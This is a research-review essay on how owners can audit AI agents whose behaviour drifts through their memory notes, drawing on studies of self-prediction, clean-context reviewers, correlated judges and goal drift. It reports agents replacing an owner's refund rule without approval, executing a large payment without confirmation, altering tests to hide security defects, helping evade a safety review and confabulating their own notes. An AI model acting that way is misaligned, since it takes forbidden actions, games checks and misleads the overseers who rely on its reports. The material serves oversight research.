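The support agent can shape its written reasons more easily than the ticket log, so its owner might skip the agent's explanation and have a person or another model read the log. People who favour this approach think the agent's testimony adds little. They agree with the optimists that the evidence is in the record, and with the sceptics that the agent may not read it reliably.

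Having someone other than the agent read the record makes sense even if the agent is honest, as long as the agent reads its own record no better than an outsider would. People usually read their own records better than outsiders do, because they remember things about their past that no document contains. Researchers have tested whether models also have this advantage.

### Predicting behavior from past behavior

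The most thorough test is Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves*, from September 2026. It used nine evaluations of AI behavior, covering matters such as lying under pressure, demographic bias and breaking company policy. It tested six small or mid-sized models, and it tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning both on and off, for twelve entries in total.

Each evaluation has several conditions, which in the sycophancy evaluation are exam subjects. For each subject, the researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user insisted on a different one. They then asked for a prediction of each rate and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A model could score well by knowing in which subjects it gives in most, even if all its predictions were too low.

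| Information supplied | Who predicted, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | An outside analyst, about the model | 0.28 |
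| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |

When the models had only a description, their predictions about themselves were nearly worthless. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to a user in any subject. Seeing their own history helped the models somewhat, but the outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, scored better when it saw that history. The average difference was −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to −0.02. This comparison covers eight of the nine evaluations, because the ninth had no conditions set aside to serve as a history.

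The analyst's lead over the models was largest on lying under pressure, where it scored 0.66 and they scored 0.21. The two were level on sycophancy, and the analyst did worse on one test of whether agents break an airline's rules.

Outsiders may read a record better than the agent does, or Claude Sonnet 4 may be a better forecaster than many of the models it was reading about. To separate these explanations, the researchers had the six smaller models read one another's histories as well as their own. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own history and 0.25 when it read another model's. Claude Sonnet 4's guesses about the models were also fairly good before it saw any history, and the history improved them by 0.08, compared with 0.13 for the models reading about themselves.

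An outsider doesn't seem to read a record better just by being an outsider. But the model that produced it has no advantage either, so an owner can pick whichever reader is best at the job.

### Answers about AI assistants in general

A model's answer about itself can be correct without containing anything specific to that model, so Blandfort and Pawar also varied whom the question was about. When they showed the models the exact test questions and replaced "you" with "capable AI agents in general", the predictions were just as accurate. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did. When the researchers compared each model's answers with every model's behavior, the answers fit that model's own behavior (0.27) barely better than the other models' behavior (0.25).

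The models did have distinctive behavior to report. On a test of academic knowledge, the models shared nearly all the reliable variation, but on some agent tests most of it was specific to one model. In both cases, the models apparently answered from a general picture of AI assistants.

Asking about "you" did make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models estimated their own rates at 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general when given only a description, and 9 points below when given the test questions. On academic knowledge, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rates as higher. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

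The question about the model itself and the question about AI agents in general originally differed in more than their subject, which could have explained the gap, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to change only the subject. The general question still did better when the description addressed the model as "you", but the two did equally well when the researchers removed "you" from the description too. The models also often answered exactly zero about themselves where they gave a graded estimate for AI agents in general, and the reverse was much rarer. The researchers had asked for a frequency, but "I would not do that" states a rule. A support agent asked how often it gives refunds outside the refund policy might also answer with a rule instead of a frequency.

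The experiment differs from the refund case in a few ways. The history was a table of conditions and measured rates, whereas an agent's notes are more like a diary, with lessons and reasons in it. The refund owner's nearest equivalent would be a table of refund rates by ticket type. None of the models was influenced by notes of its own while it read, and they predicted tendencies across situations, not changes over time. No reader did well with these tables, since even the analyst's correlation of 0.28 is weak.

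Blandfort and Pawar accept that an agent could describe itself accurately without introspection if it could look up its own behavioral record. This is close to the optimists' argument, but the accuracy would come from the record, so someone else who read it could describe the agent accurately too.

### A copy without the notes

When an agent's values drift through its notes, the record can be read by a clean-context copy, which is the same model started without those notes. Because the weights never changed, the copy is the model as it was before the notes existed. It can read "offer refunds early" as a line in a file, without being instructed to follow it. For the retrained agent, every new session starts from the changed weights, so its owner would need to have saved the old ones to run such a copy.

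Suppose the refund owner tries this in June. The owner has to start the session in an empty folder, because OpenClaw would otherwise load AGENTS.md at startup and produce the drifted agent again. The owner then supplies, as documents:

- the versions of AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md from before and after 14 May
- the transcript of the session in which the agent made the edit
- the ticket log for the weeks on either side

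The prompt asks what changed in this support agent's behavior and what evidence there is for each possible reason. It should probably not mention that the agent runs on the same model as the reader. On a test of misuse under pressure, the smaller models that Blandfort and Pawar studied predicted a rate of zero for themselves and for every model they were asked about by name, but gave graded answers about AI agents in general.

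The copy should be able to report that the agent replaced the owner's rule, that the transcript contains no approval from the owner, and that the lesson about ratings was already in MEMORY.md. It might add that the lesson describes what customers like, not necessarily what the owner wants. The drifted agent could report all of this too, but the rule it was questioning would still be among its instructions.

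The owner still has to decide how to give the copy the original rule. The first-day agent had "refund only when policy allows" in its instructions, and a copy with no instructions might treat generous refunds as good service. If the owner wants to know how the first-day agent would have judged the edit, the copy needs the old rule in its instructions. For a more neutral reading, the owner can provide both rules as documents. The owner could also try both methods and see whether the verdicts differ.

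No study seems to have tested how well a clean-context copy reviews an agent's notes. In the closest study, Song compared Claude's reviews of code and documents under different conditions, and a new session had a clear advantage only over a repeated review. Reviewers in a new session scored 23.8 when they also saw the original request and 28.6 when they saw only the finished work. This is relevant to how much the owner should explain, though the gap could be due to chance.

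Song also cites a study by Tsui (2026) that supports the idea more directly. Models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it appeared as someone else's text. The rate of such failures averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. These models lacked extended reasoning, so the rate may be lower for current ones.

### Blind spots that the copy shares

Leaving out the notes removes only the faults that the notes introduced. If the model gives too much weight to customer ratings in general, the copy may find the lesson about ratings as persuasive as the agent did.

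A later experiment, Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reused the same planted errors and added reviewers from other companies. Findings overlapped by 52.2% between two sessions of the same model and by 37–46% between different models. A review by Claude in a new session and a review by another company's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

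A different model may not always be the better second reader. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside reviewers, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

Adding more models helps less than you would expect from their number. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within the same provider. This seems at odds with Song's lower overlap between models, but Song's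 reviewers had to find errors in long texts, while the judges assessed answers put in front of them. If five models agree that the agent's edit was harmless, the refund owner should give that rather less weight than five independent opinions.

A reader can also miss a problem because it hasn't seen the relevant material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which an AI judge flagged a bad answer only after it also saw the three passages the answer was based on. Similarly, a copy that reads only the agent's lessons couldn't tell whether the tickets support them.

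### Whether reading the notes sways the reader

The copy starts without the notes, but it has to read them to do its job, and they may influence it as they influenced the agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages in the simulation urged them to favor low emissions. GPT-4o-mini gradually shifted toward favoring low emissions, while the newer models barely drifted from the profit goal over 30 steps.

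The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after its 30 steps, with its drifted history in their context windows. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure on their own, now adopted the drift. Versions with reasoning resisted better. Across the fund experiments, only GPT-5.1 was consistently unaffected.

This is weaker evidence against the clean-context copy than it looks, because the models in this experiment were continuing a task and could see from the history how it had gone so far, while an auditor has no trades to make. Several of the models that failed had also identified the correct goal but not fully acted on it, for instance by putting new money into the right stocks without selling the wrong ones. An auditor that identified the correct goal would have done most of what its owner needs. The experiment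 does suggest that an owner shouldn't let the copy answer tickets between questions about the notes.

A model's own history can have the same effect. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the original goal. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched reliably, as did the GPT and Gemini models. So for some models, starting again without the history is safer than correcting the instructions and carrying on.

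### What the agent may know that a reader does not

Defenders of self-report can reply that the agent has advantages over other readers. It made the decisions, so it may be able to identify which notes it used. It may also be able to direct a reader to the right entries among thousands, and it can answer questions.

Some evidence suggests that an agent has information about its latest decision that a reader lacks. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results and uses them to produce later words. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) asked models whether an answer they had just given came from a document or from their own knowledge. When the researchers replaced the stored results with those from a different run, the models' reports changed, although the document and the wording of the answer stayed the same. The reports therefore depended partly on results stored while the model produced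 the answer.

A clean-context copy doesn't have these leftovers. It could rebuild them only by processing exactly the same text as the agent, including the notes, and then its context would no longer be clean. The agent also loses them when the session ends, so in June it may have something to add about the refund it issued a minute ago, but not about the edit it made on 14 May. Even a report that depends on this information can be inaccurate.

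The best evidence that such reports are useful comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make and explain decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors.

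To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, the researchers substituted explanations from models in other families that had made the same decision. These helped less, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family. The advantage of a model's own explanations was small, but it appeared in all five families, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. Between about 6% and 15% of a model's own explanations misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2 explained that it let a car drive straight on because it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians.

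*Would this change your answer?* offers contrary evidence. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behavior in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find what caused it. In one case, a model had helped an employee secretly get around a safety review because of a line in its instructions about being "direct, honest, and bold". Tracing the behavior to that line is much like asking which line in AGENTS.md led to a refund.

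The researchers showed models their own transcripts and asked whether a given edit would change what they had done. After training on such questions, two Qwen models did much better than before, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts as an outsider. In a further test, two small models each learned to predict both themselves and the other, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

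These results conflict less than they appear to. Mayne and colleagues measured how much free-form explanations helped others. Karvonen and colleagues asked for yes-or-no predictions, and they looked for a special advantage only in models with 8 billion parameters. There may be a small advantage that a strong reader can make up for.

A copy of the agent that hasn't read the notes may share the agent's self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a finding that models are best at predicting models similar to themselves, with no additional advantage when they predict themselves. No model is more similar to the agent than a copy with the same weights. If the agent's self-knowledge comes from similarity, the owner can get it from the copy without the notes' influence.

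An outsider can also learn a good deal about which notes an agent used. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) had an AI judge review 8,000 recorded runs of coding agents without questioning the agents. For each note, the judge checked what the agent had seen, whether it already had the same information, and what it did next. Most of the notes the memory systems supplied were irrelevant, and the agents left 51–80% of the relevant ones unused. An agent that explained its decisions by listing everything in its context window would therefore usually be wrong.

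The judge had some help because it also saw the correct solution to each task. Its method can show that an agent acted in line with a note, but only replaying the decision without the note would show whether the note changed it. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes another way to work out, from outside the agent, why it made a particular decision.

There seems to be no comparable evidence that an agent is a good guide to its own archive. The agent might save a reader time, since it can search its notes and may recognize its own shorthand. But the refund agent could point to the lesson about ratings and leave out the owner's original rule, and a reader who relied on it would miss the most important document. A reader can avoid this by searching the archive before asking the agent where to look.

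Questioning the agent is also mostly untested. Mayne and colleagues mention it as an advantage of self-explanations, but their experiment used single explanations with no follow-up. Wu found that most models give in when a questioner merely expresses a different preference, which suggests that a long interview could make an account worse. A clean-context copy can also answer questions, and the owner can start a new copy for each one so that it feels no pressure to agree with an earlier answer.

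## Whether the notes contain what actually moved the behavior

An agent or a clean-context copy of it can find the cause of a change in the notes only if the notes caused it. The refund agent's behavior matches a rule in its notes, which suggests that the rule caused it. But an agent's context window usually holds several kinds of stored text, and the line that best explains a behavior may not be the text that produces it. Researchers have tested this by altering the stored text and checking whether the agent still behaves the same way.

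### Damaged traces and damaged lessons

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They tested four systems in which an agent learns from stored experience while its weights stay fixed, on 13 models in nine environments, including web shopping, simulated household chores, mathematics and factual questions. Each system stored raw traces of earlier successes, condensed notes, or both.

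The researchers damaged the raw traces and the condensed notes in several ways. They emptied the traces but left the heading above them, shuffled the steps, or swapped in traces from unrelated tasks. They emptied the notes, garbled some of the words, replaced the notes with platitudes such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", or filled the space with symbols. If the damage changed what an agent did, they counted the agent as faithful to its experience, meaning that its decisions depended on that experience.

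Damaging an agent's traces usually made it perform worse. One system, running on Qwen3-235B, completed 78.4% of its household tasks, but only 47.8% when irrelevant traces replaced its reference examples. Replacing its condensed notes with symbols lowered the rate only to 77.6%. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agent's own traces cut the rate from 75.4% to 47.0%. In another system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53 of 100 factual questions correctly with its notes intact and between 47 and 56 with them damaged, differences that could be due to chance.

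The researchers used ReasoningBank, which stores only condensed notes, to test whether agents neglect their notes only when they have something richer to copy. Removing the notes made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at all four kinds of web task. But garbling them or replacing them with symbols barely mattered, and sometimes the agent did slightly better. Some of the benefit apparently came from having a block of text present, regardless of its content.

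Zhao and colleagues propose three causes:

- Condensed notes are often too vague to act on, or don't fit the task at hand.
- Models give them little weight. In Qwen3 models, a measure of how strongly each part of the prompt affected the output stayed low for condensed notes throughout the network. It was moderate for raw traces, and in the later layers it was highest for the task in progress.
- For some tasks, the model already knows enough. On two further sets of factual questions, damage to either kind of experience made little difference.

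A follow-up, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026), lets agents retrieve experience when they need it, and finds that how agents use experience matters as well as how the system stores it. An agent that had to retrieve a note before using it would also leave a log entry, which could help people explain its decision later.

In one of the failures in the original study, a condensed note probably did change the behavior, and the agent's own explanation was right. A user asked a shopping agent how much refund to expect, including shipping, for an order canceled in 2022. The agent's notes included advice not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this advice in its reasoning, answered from the visible total and failed the task. Without its notes, it opened the order and succeeded.

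Success rates can hide effects like this. If notes help the agent succeed at some tasks and make it fail about as many others, the average stays the same even though the notes keep changing the agent's behavior. The garbled notes are also weak evidence, because in the published example error markers replaced only a few words and the advice was still mostly readable. The irrelevant and symbol-filled notes are a better test. The largest drop with Qwen3-235B came from replacing examples that people had selected in advance. Emptying the traces that the agent had gathered itself caused a drop of only 6.8 percentage points.

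Even so, the result is a problem for self-reports. Suppose the refund agent's software loads the lesson "refunded customers rate us highly" together with three old tickets that ended in refunds. When asked why it refunds early, the agent will probably cite the lesson because, unlike the tickets, it looks like a reason. But the agent may be copying the tickets. The owner could find the lesson exactly as quoted, delete it, and see the early refunds continue.

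However, all of these experiments measured skill at tasks, not priorities. An agent heating something in a simulated kitchen has to know which steps work and in what order. A summary loses much of that, but a priority like "don't ask first" fits in a single line.

### Notes about caution and honesty

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studies that kind of line. In one experiment, a model did a minor coding chore, such as deleting a to-do file, and asked the user to confirm. The user told it to stop asking, and the model wrote itself a note. In a new session, the same model received a high-stakes request with either the note, the raw transcript of the chore, or no memory. An action counted as unsafe if the model went ahead without the check the situation called for.

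In another experiment, models repaired outdated tests for correct code and kept notes on how they did it. They then faced 50 cases where the test was right and the code contained a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The researchers counted how often a model changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect.

The table gives both results as percentages. Each cell lists the figures for no memory, the transcript and the note, in that order. The unsafe-action figures are for requests from everyday life, though the notes came from coding chores.

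| Model | Unsafe actions | Defects hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 / 34 / 79 | 11 / 45 / 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 / 23 / 58 | 12 / 9 / 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 / 14 / 39 | 3 / 1 / 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 / 17 / 16 | 5 / 1 / 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 5 |

In this study the condensed note was usually the stronger cause, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears in both studies and lost the most caution from notes in this one. The results may differ because summaries leave out details. This makes a lesson about how to do a task less useful, but it makes a permission broader, because the note no longer ties it to the occasion on which someone gave it.

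In one case, a user had let Sonnet 4.6 delete some benchmark results without checking. The model's note began "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". With that note loaded, the model went ahead with a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all ten attempts, compared with none without the note. This explanation is incomplete, because on tasks that involved a batch of decisions, transcripts did at least as much harm as notes in three of the five Claude models, and Liang and colleagues don't know why. They also designed their scenarios to provoke the failure, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

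The line "Offer refunds early" is more like these notes than like a tip about web shopping. If the refund agent cites it as the reason for its behavior, the agent is probably right. But a note can cause a behavior without describing it. Notes that a judge model rated as fairly narrow in scope still led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for those rated broadest, so someone who judged a narrow note harmless would usually have been wrong.

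The link between a note and its effect can also be hard to guess. One user mentioned to Claude Opus 4.8 that they had stopped showing people their knitting because they once felt "picked apart", and the model made a note of it. In a later session, the model compared two poems and preferred the user's in all four replies. Without any notes, it preferred the other poem 40 times out of 40. To explain its preference correctly, the model would have had to connect it to the remark about knitting.

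How broadly a model applies a note depends on the model as well as on the text. After similar chores and similar user complaints, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 79% of everyday cases and Fable 5 in 5%, although each was reading its own notes. A complete explanation of why an agent changed would therefore have to include something about its weights, which neither a note-keeping agent nor a retrained one can read.

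### What remained after the old self-description came back

An owner who finds a line that seems to explain a change will naturally put the old text back, as Tallam did with the decisive agent, whose memories stayed in place. Tallam expressed what was left as a ratio, dividing the change that remained after the restoration by the whole change:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

The numbers are the decisiveness scores at the start (2.0), at the height of the change (7.0) and after the restoration (5.4). A ratio of 0 would mean that the old behavior had fully returned, and 1 that restoring the file had no effect. Thoroughness and openness about uncertainty recovered even less. Both fell from 7.0 to 3.8 and rose only to 4.0 after the restoration, a ratio of 0.94.

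These figures are rough. Each is an average over five tasks, so a one-point change on a single task moves it by 0.2. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer with the agent's current self-description shown beside it. Decisiveness had already reached 7.0, the top of the scale, with the edited self-description alone, so the score could not have risen further even if the memories added to it.

The content of the memories raises a bigger doubt. They came from users who told the agent, among other things, that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness", and asked it to remember this. An assistant that then gives quick answers is arguably doing its job, although the restored self-description warned against sacrificing caution for speed. The experiment also had no agent that received these requests but kept the careful self-description throughout. Such an agent might have scored 5.4 too,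 in which case the edit had no lasting effect and the edited agent was just following its users' wishes.

On either interpretation, the reason was probably in the memories, so an owner who wants an accurate report should have the agent, or whoever reads for it, go through everything the agent loads.

Tallam ranks the parts of an agent by how easily people can observe them:

| Part of the agent | Observability | What people can do about it |
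|---|---|---|
| Self-description | High | Compare versions, approve or restore edits |
| Memory | Medium | Read entries, review what the agent tends to store |
| Post-training | Indirect | Test the model's behavior |
| Pretraining | Indirect | Test the model's behavior from outside |
| Weight changes during use | Very low | Save earlier weights, test behavior |

Memory ranks below the self-description because people can read an entry without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions. The ranking is a judgment, not a measurement, but the harmless-looking notes that Liang and colleagues tested support this part of it. Tallam also proposes a rough score for how hard each part is to govern. It multiplies how fast the part changes by how much it affects the rest of the agent and how hard it is to reverse, then divides by how observable it is. With illustrative values, memory scores 0.61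 and the self-description 0.02, because owners can easily see and undo edits to the self-description.

The May 2026 version of the paper adds a ten-task pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Tallam converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured its distance from the original agent's answer, rather than using a judge model. The ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. This time, the memory was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to decisiveness. If the trait really survived in such a memory, reading the notes would do little to reveal it.

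But the distance shows only that the answers differ, not that they became more decisive. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at the start and 575 after the restoration, so the agent may have picked up only the brevity of the entries. Tallam accepts that the pilot doesn't establish memory as the cause. A larger planned experiment will add a version with the old self-description and an empty memory, but Tallam points out that this version gets the same input as the original agent and so should behave the same way.

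The same applies to the refund agent. As long as its model, software and tools stay the same, whatever changed its behavior must be somewhere in the text it loads, though not necessarily in a sentence the agent could quote as a reason.

### Changes spread over many entries

The examples so far have mostly involved one decisive note. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for more gradual drift. They ran OpenClaw agents through 24-turn conversations about everyday work, without an attacker, and examined what the agents had written to their files. They gave each changed file three scores from 0 to 3, for weaker confirmation habits, wider use of tools and unchecked autonomy. They then multiplied each file's average score by 1 to 3, depending on the file's importance, and added up the results. If the only change were an edit to MEMORY.md with the worst rating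 on all three, the total would be 9.

The routine conversations had average scores between 3.9 and 6.7, depending on the model. Conversations with a planted malicious instruction had average scores between 3.7 and 7.1, so ordinary use did about as much damage by this measure. Most of the risky edits were in MEMORY.md and the daily notes, so an owner who guarded only SOUL.md would have missed them. Fifty conversations that started from real users' chats scored lower but still led to some risky edits in every model.

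The score is limited evidence of gradual drift. It counts only the most severe passage in each file, so it can't distinguish one bad entry from twenty mild ones that add up. It also rates only the stored text, not what the agent later does with it.

Other results suggest that both kinds of drift occur. In the study by Liang and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 hid 52% of the defects after a single test-repair session. Opus 4.7 hid about 11% after one session, roughly its rate with no memory, and 70% after five. Each figure is based on only six sets of notes, so the exact numbers could easily shift, but it would be hard to name one session as the cause of Opus 4.7's drift. By contrast, Dabas and colleagues found in the tool-drift experiments that even a small share of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect.

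Suppose the refund agent had never written "offer refunds early" but had stored forty true entries about customers who were pleased with a quick refund, none of which contained a rule. The owner could delete any one of them without changing the agent's behavior, and might conclude that none of them mattered. An accurate self-report would attribute the behavior to the entries' combined effect, but an agent asked for a reason may well cite one memorable customer, which would be misleading even though the entry is real.

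Researchers can measure an entry's influence. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that estimates how each candidate memory affects the model's answer and keeps only those that help. To detect an effect that several entries produce together, researchers would also have to remove entries in groups and replay the decision.

Judging entries one at a time from their text is less reliable. Xu and colleagues had other models inspect each edit and reverse the ones they judged dangerous. The best version brought the risk score close to zero, but it also reversed between 49% and 61% of the harmless edits. An agent that reviewed its own history this way might blame its drift on many entries that did not contribute to it.

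### When notes become training data

Note drift and weight drift are no longer distinct if a company trains the model on its notes. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, propose doing this every night. A model extracts facts, corrections and preferences from the day's conversations and writes about twenty short practice conversations for each item. Training on these practice conversations produces an adapter, and the agent starts the next morning with an empty context window.

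They tested the method on ten long, simulated software projects with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The trained model answered 80.4% of questions about the original conversations correctly with no text to consult. The base model, without the adapter, answered 36.8% correctly from a history that had been summarized three times and 90.1% from the full original conversation. The questions tested recall more than conduct, but the extracted preferences include how the user wants the model to work, such as whether to confirm before a destructive operation. Training could put a note like "just proceed" into the weights in the same way.

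Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, train a model to behave without a text as it did with the text in front of it. They tested a 14-billion-parameter model on 50 successive factual updates, without allowing earlier texts to be kept. By the end, the model retained 88.9% of the improvement that the texts had given it, and its performance on other questions had hardly changed. Their tests also cover lessons from an agent's experience and changes to a model's persona.

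If the refund agent went through this, its owner could restore "refund only when policy allows" in AGENTS.md and the agent might still refund early. An honest agent that searched its current notes would find no reason for the early refunds. The change log might show that the notes once contained the other rule, but also that it had been removed. A copy with a clean context would have the same drift, unless the owner had saved the old weights and ran the copy on them.

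Dennis and colleagues report that production assistants overwhelmingly don't update their weights for individual users, so storing experience in the weights is mostly a future possibility. Tallam expects the effects to compound, since an agent's self-description influences what it stores, and what it stores can later become training data. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues for moving selected experience into the weights, but only if developers record where each piece came from and keep earlier versions of the model so they can revert.

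If an agent had records of which notes went into its training, it could check them, but they might not show how the training changed its behavior. Models trained on insecure code behaved harmfully on unrelated topics, and a list of their training examples would have shown only code.

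## Whether the notes are accurate, and who wrote them

An agent can find and read every note that changed its behavior, repeat them honestly, and still give a false account because the notes are wrong. The refund agent's lesson, "refunded customers rate us highly", was probably true. But the agent could have misread its tickets, and the happy customers could have been the ones who got a fast reply, with or without a refund. The false lesson would still have led to the same rule and early refunds.

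How badly this damages the agent's report depends on the wording. "I refund early because I concluded that refunded customers rate us highly" would still be correct, because the agent did reach that conclusion and it changed the agent's behavior. If the agent instead said "I refund early because refunded customers rate us highly", it would be presenting the mistake to the owner as a fact about customers.

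### Reflections on the wrong task

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for notes that were false when written. They studied old logs from the public code repository of Reflexion, a method in which an agent that fails a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, and its tasks came from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores.

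The agent needed at least one reflection on 50 of the 134 tasks. On 16 of those 50, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the object the task was about. One task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections on it were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the correct task appeared again at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, in which an agent stores a false account of its task and keeps acting on it despite contrary evidence.

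If someone had asked this agent why it kept looking for a tomato, it could have cited 14 notes that all agreed. Their agreement would have been very weak evidence that they were accurate, because the agent wrote each one after reading earlier ones.

The researchers then stopped asking the agent to diagnose its own failures and had a program search the log for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating. When the agent wrote its reflections from this list, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average share of near-copies fell from 64% to 10%. Part of the improvement probably came from the wording of the new prompt, which restated the task just above the list of failures and told the agent to name the exact objects, so the agent could get the object right by copying it.

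GPT-3.5 is also a very old model. When GPT-4o mini did the same 16 tasks with ordinary reflections, it solved only two, but all 142 reflections named the right object. Current models are therefore unlikely to confuse a mug with a tomato. But a reflection can name the right object and still be wrong about why the attempt failed, and the researchers didn't measure how often that happened.

It is less clear how much the false notes hurt the agent's performance. When the researchers wiped the memory before each attempt, the agent solved two tasks on the first try that had taken it seven and eight tries with its notes. It still did not solve the other 14 in ten attempts, so those tasks were hard for it even without the notes.

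The paper's solve counts also conflict. According to the text, the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but the results table lists a success on every task after 2 to 14 attempts, 12 of them within ten. The table is more likely to be right, because its figures add up to 121, the number of reflections, and an agent that writes one reflection after each failure stops writing them when it succeeds.

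If so, the agent solved ten tasks with false notes and later failed the same ten with no notes. It is also hard to see how an agent that wrote only about tomatoes put a mug in a coffee machine. A mismatch between the old logs and the task names would explain this and a count of exactly zero. Someone should rerun the original experiment before relying on that figure.

Notes may go wrong more often when feedback is vague. On coding problems, where a failed test shows which input caused the failure, the reflections got stuck on 4 of 23 problems (17%). In a shopping simulation where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, they got stuck on 55 of 67 (82%). More than half of those stuck reflections mentioned a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which of the shopper's requirements the item didn't meet.

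A customer rating is vague in the same way. A score of 95 doesn't show whether the customer liked the refund, the speed or the tone, so the refund agent has to guess, and its guess then appears in MEMORY.md as a finding.

### Lessons from chance

A note can describe an event correctly but record the wrong lesson from it. People often judge a decision by its outcome, even when the outcome was due to luck. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether an agent's notes can carry this bias into its next decision.

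Each of 256 invented scenarios had a routine task, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that could do it. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool worked 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, but it failed. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions from ReasoningBank. A new session of the same model then received the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

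Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% when the session instead had either an irrelevant note or a lesson written after a success. The lesson had this effect only when the session was also told about the failure. When the session was told that the last run had succeeded, it chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time with the same lesson.

After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Opus 5.5 wrote in one of its lessons that a single failure "does not show the selection was wrong".

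Some of the switches may have been sensible, because in half of the scenarios a recent failure could have meant that the tool had broken. In those scenarios, the lessons raised the rate by about 18 percentage points. In the other half, which included a statement that failures were independent of each other, they raised it by only about 4.

Lucky successes had almost no effect. When the worse tool had happened to work, the new session chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. This seems to conflict with the simulated support agent that began favoring refunds after a single high rating. But these models had a long log showing that the lucky tool was worse, while the support agent had no such evidence against refunds.

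The request for a lesson may be part of the cause. Under ReasoningBank's instructions, the model must reflect after a failure on why the attempt failed and how to prevent that, which assumes that something needs fixing. When Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, the rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, with the option to say that nothing needs to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large 4. No tool actually broke in these tests, so it is unknown whether the remedies would make models overlook real faults.

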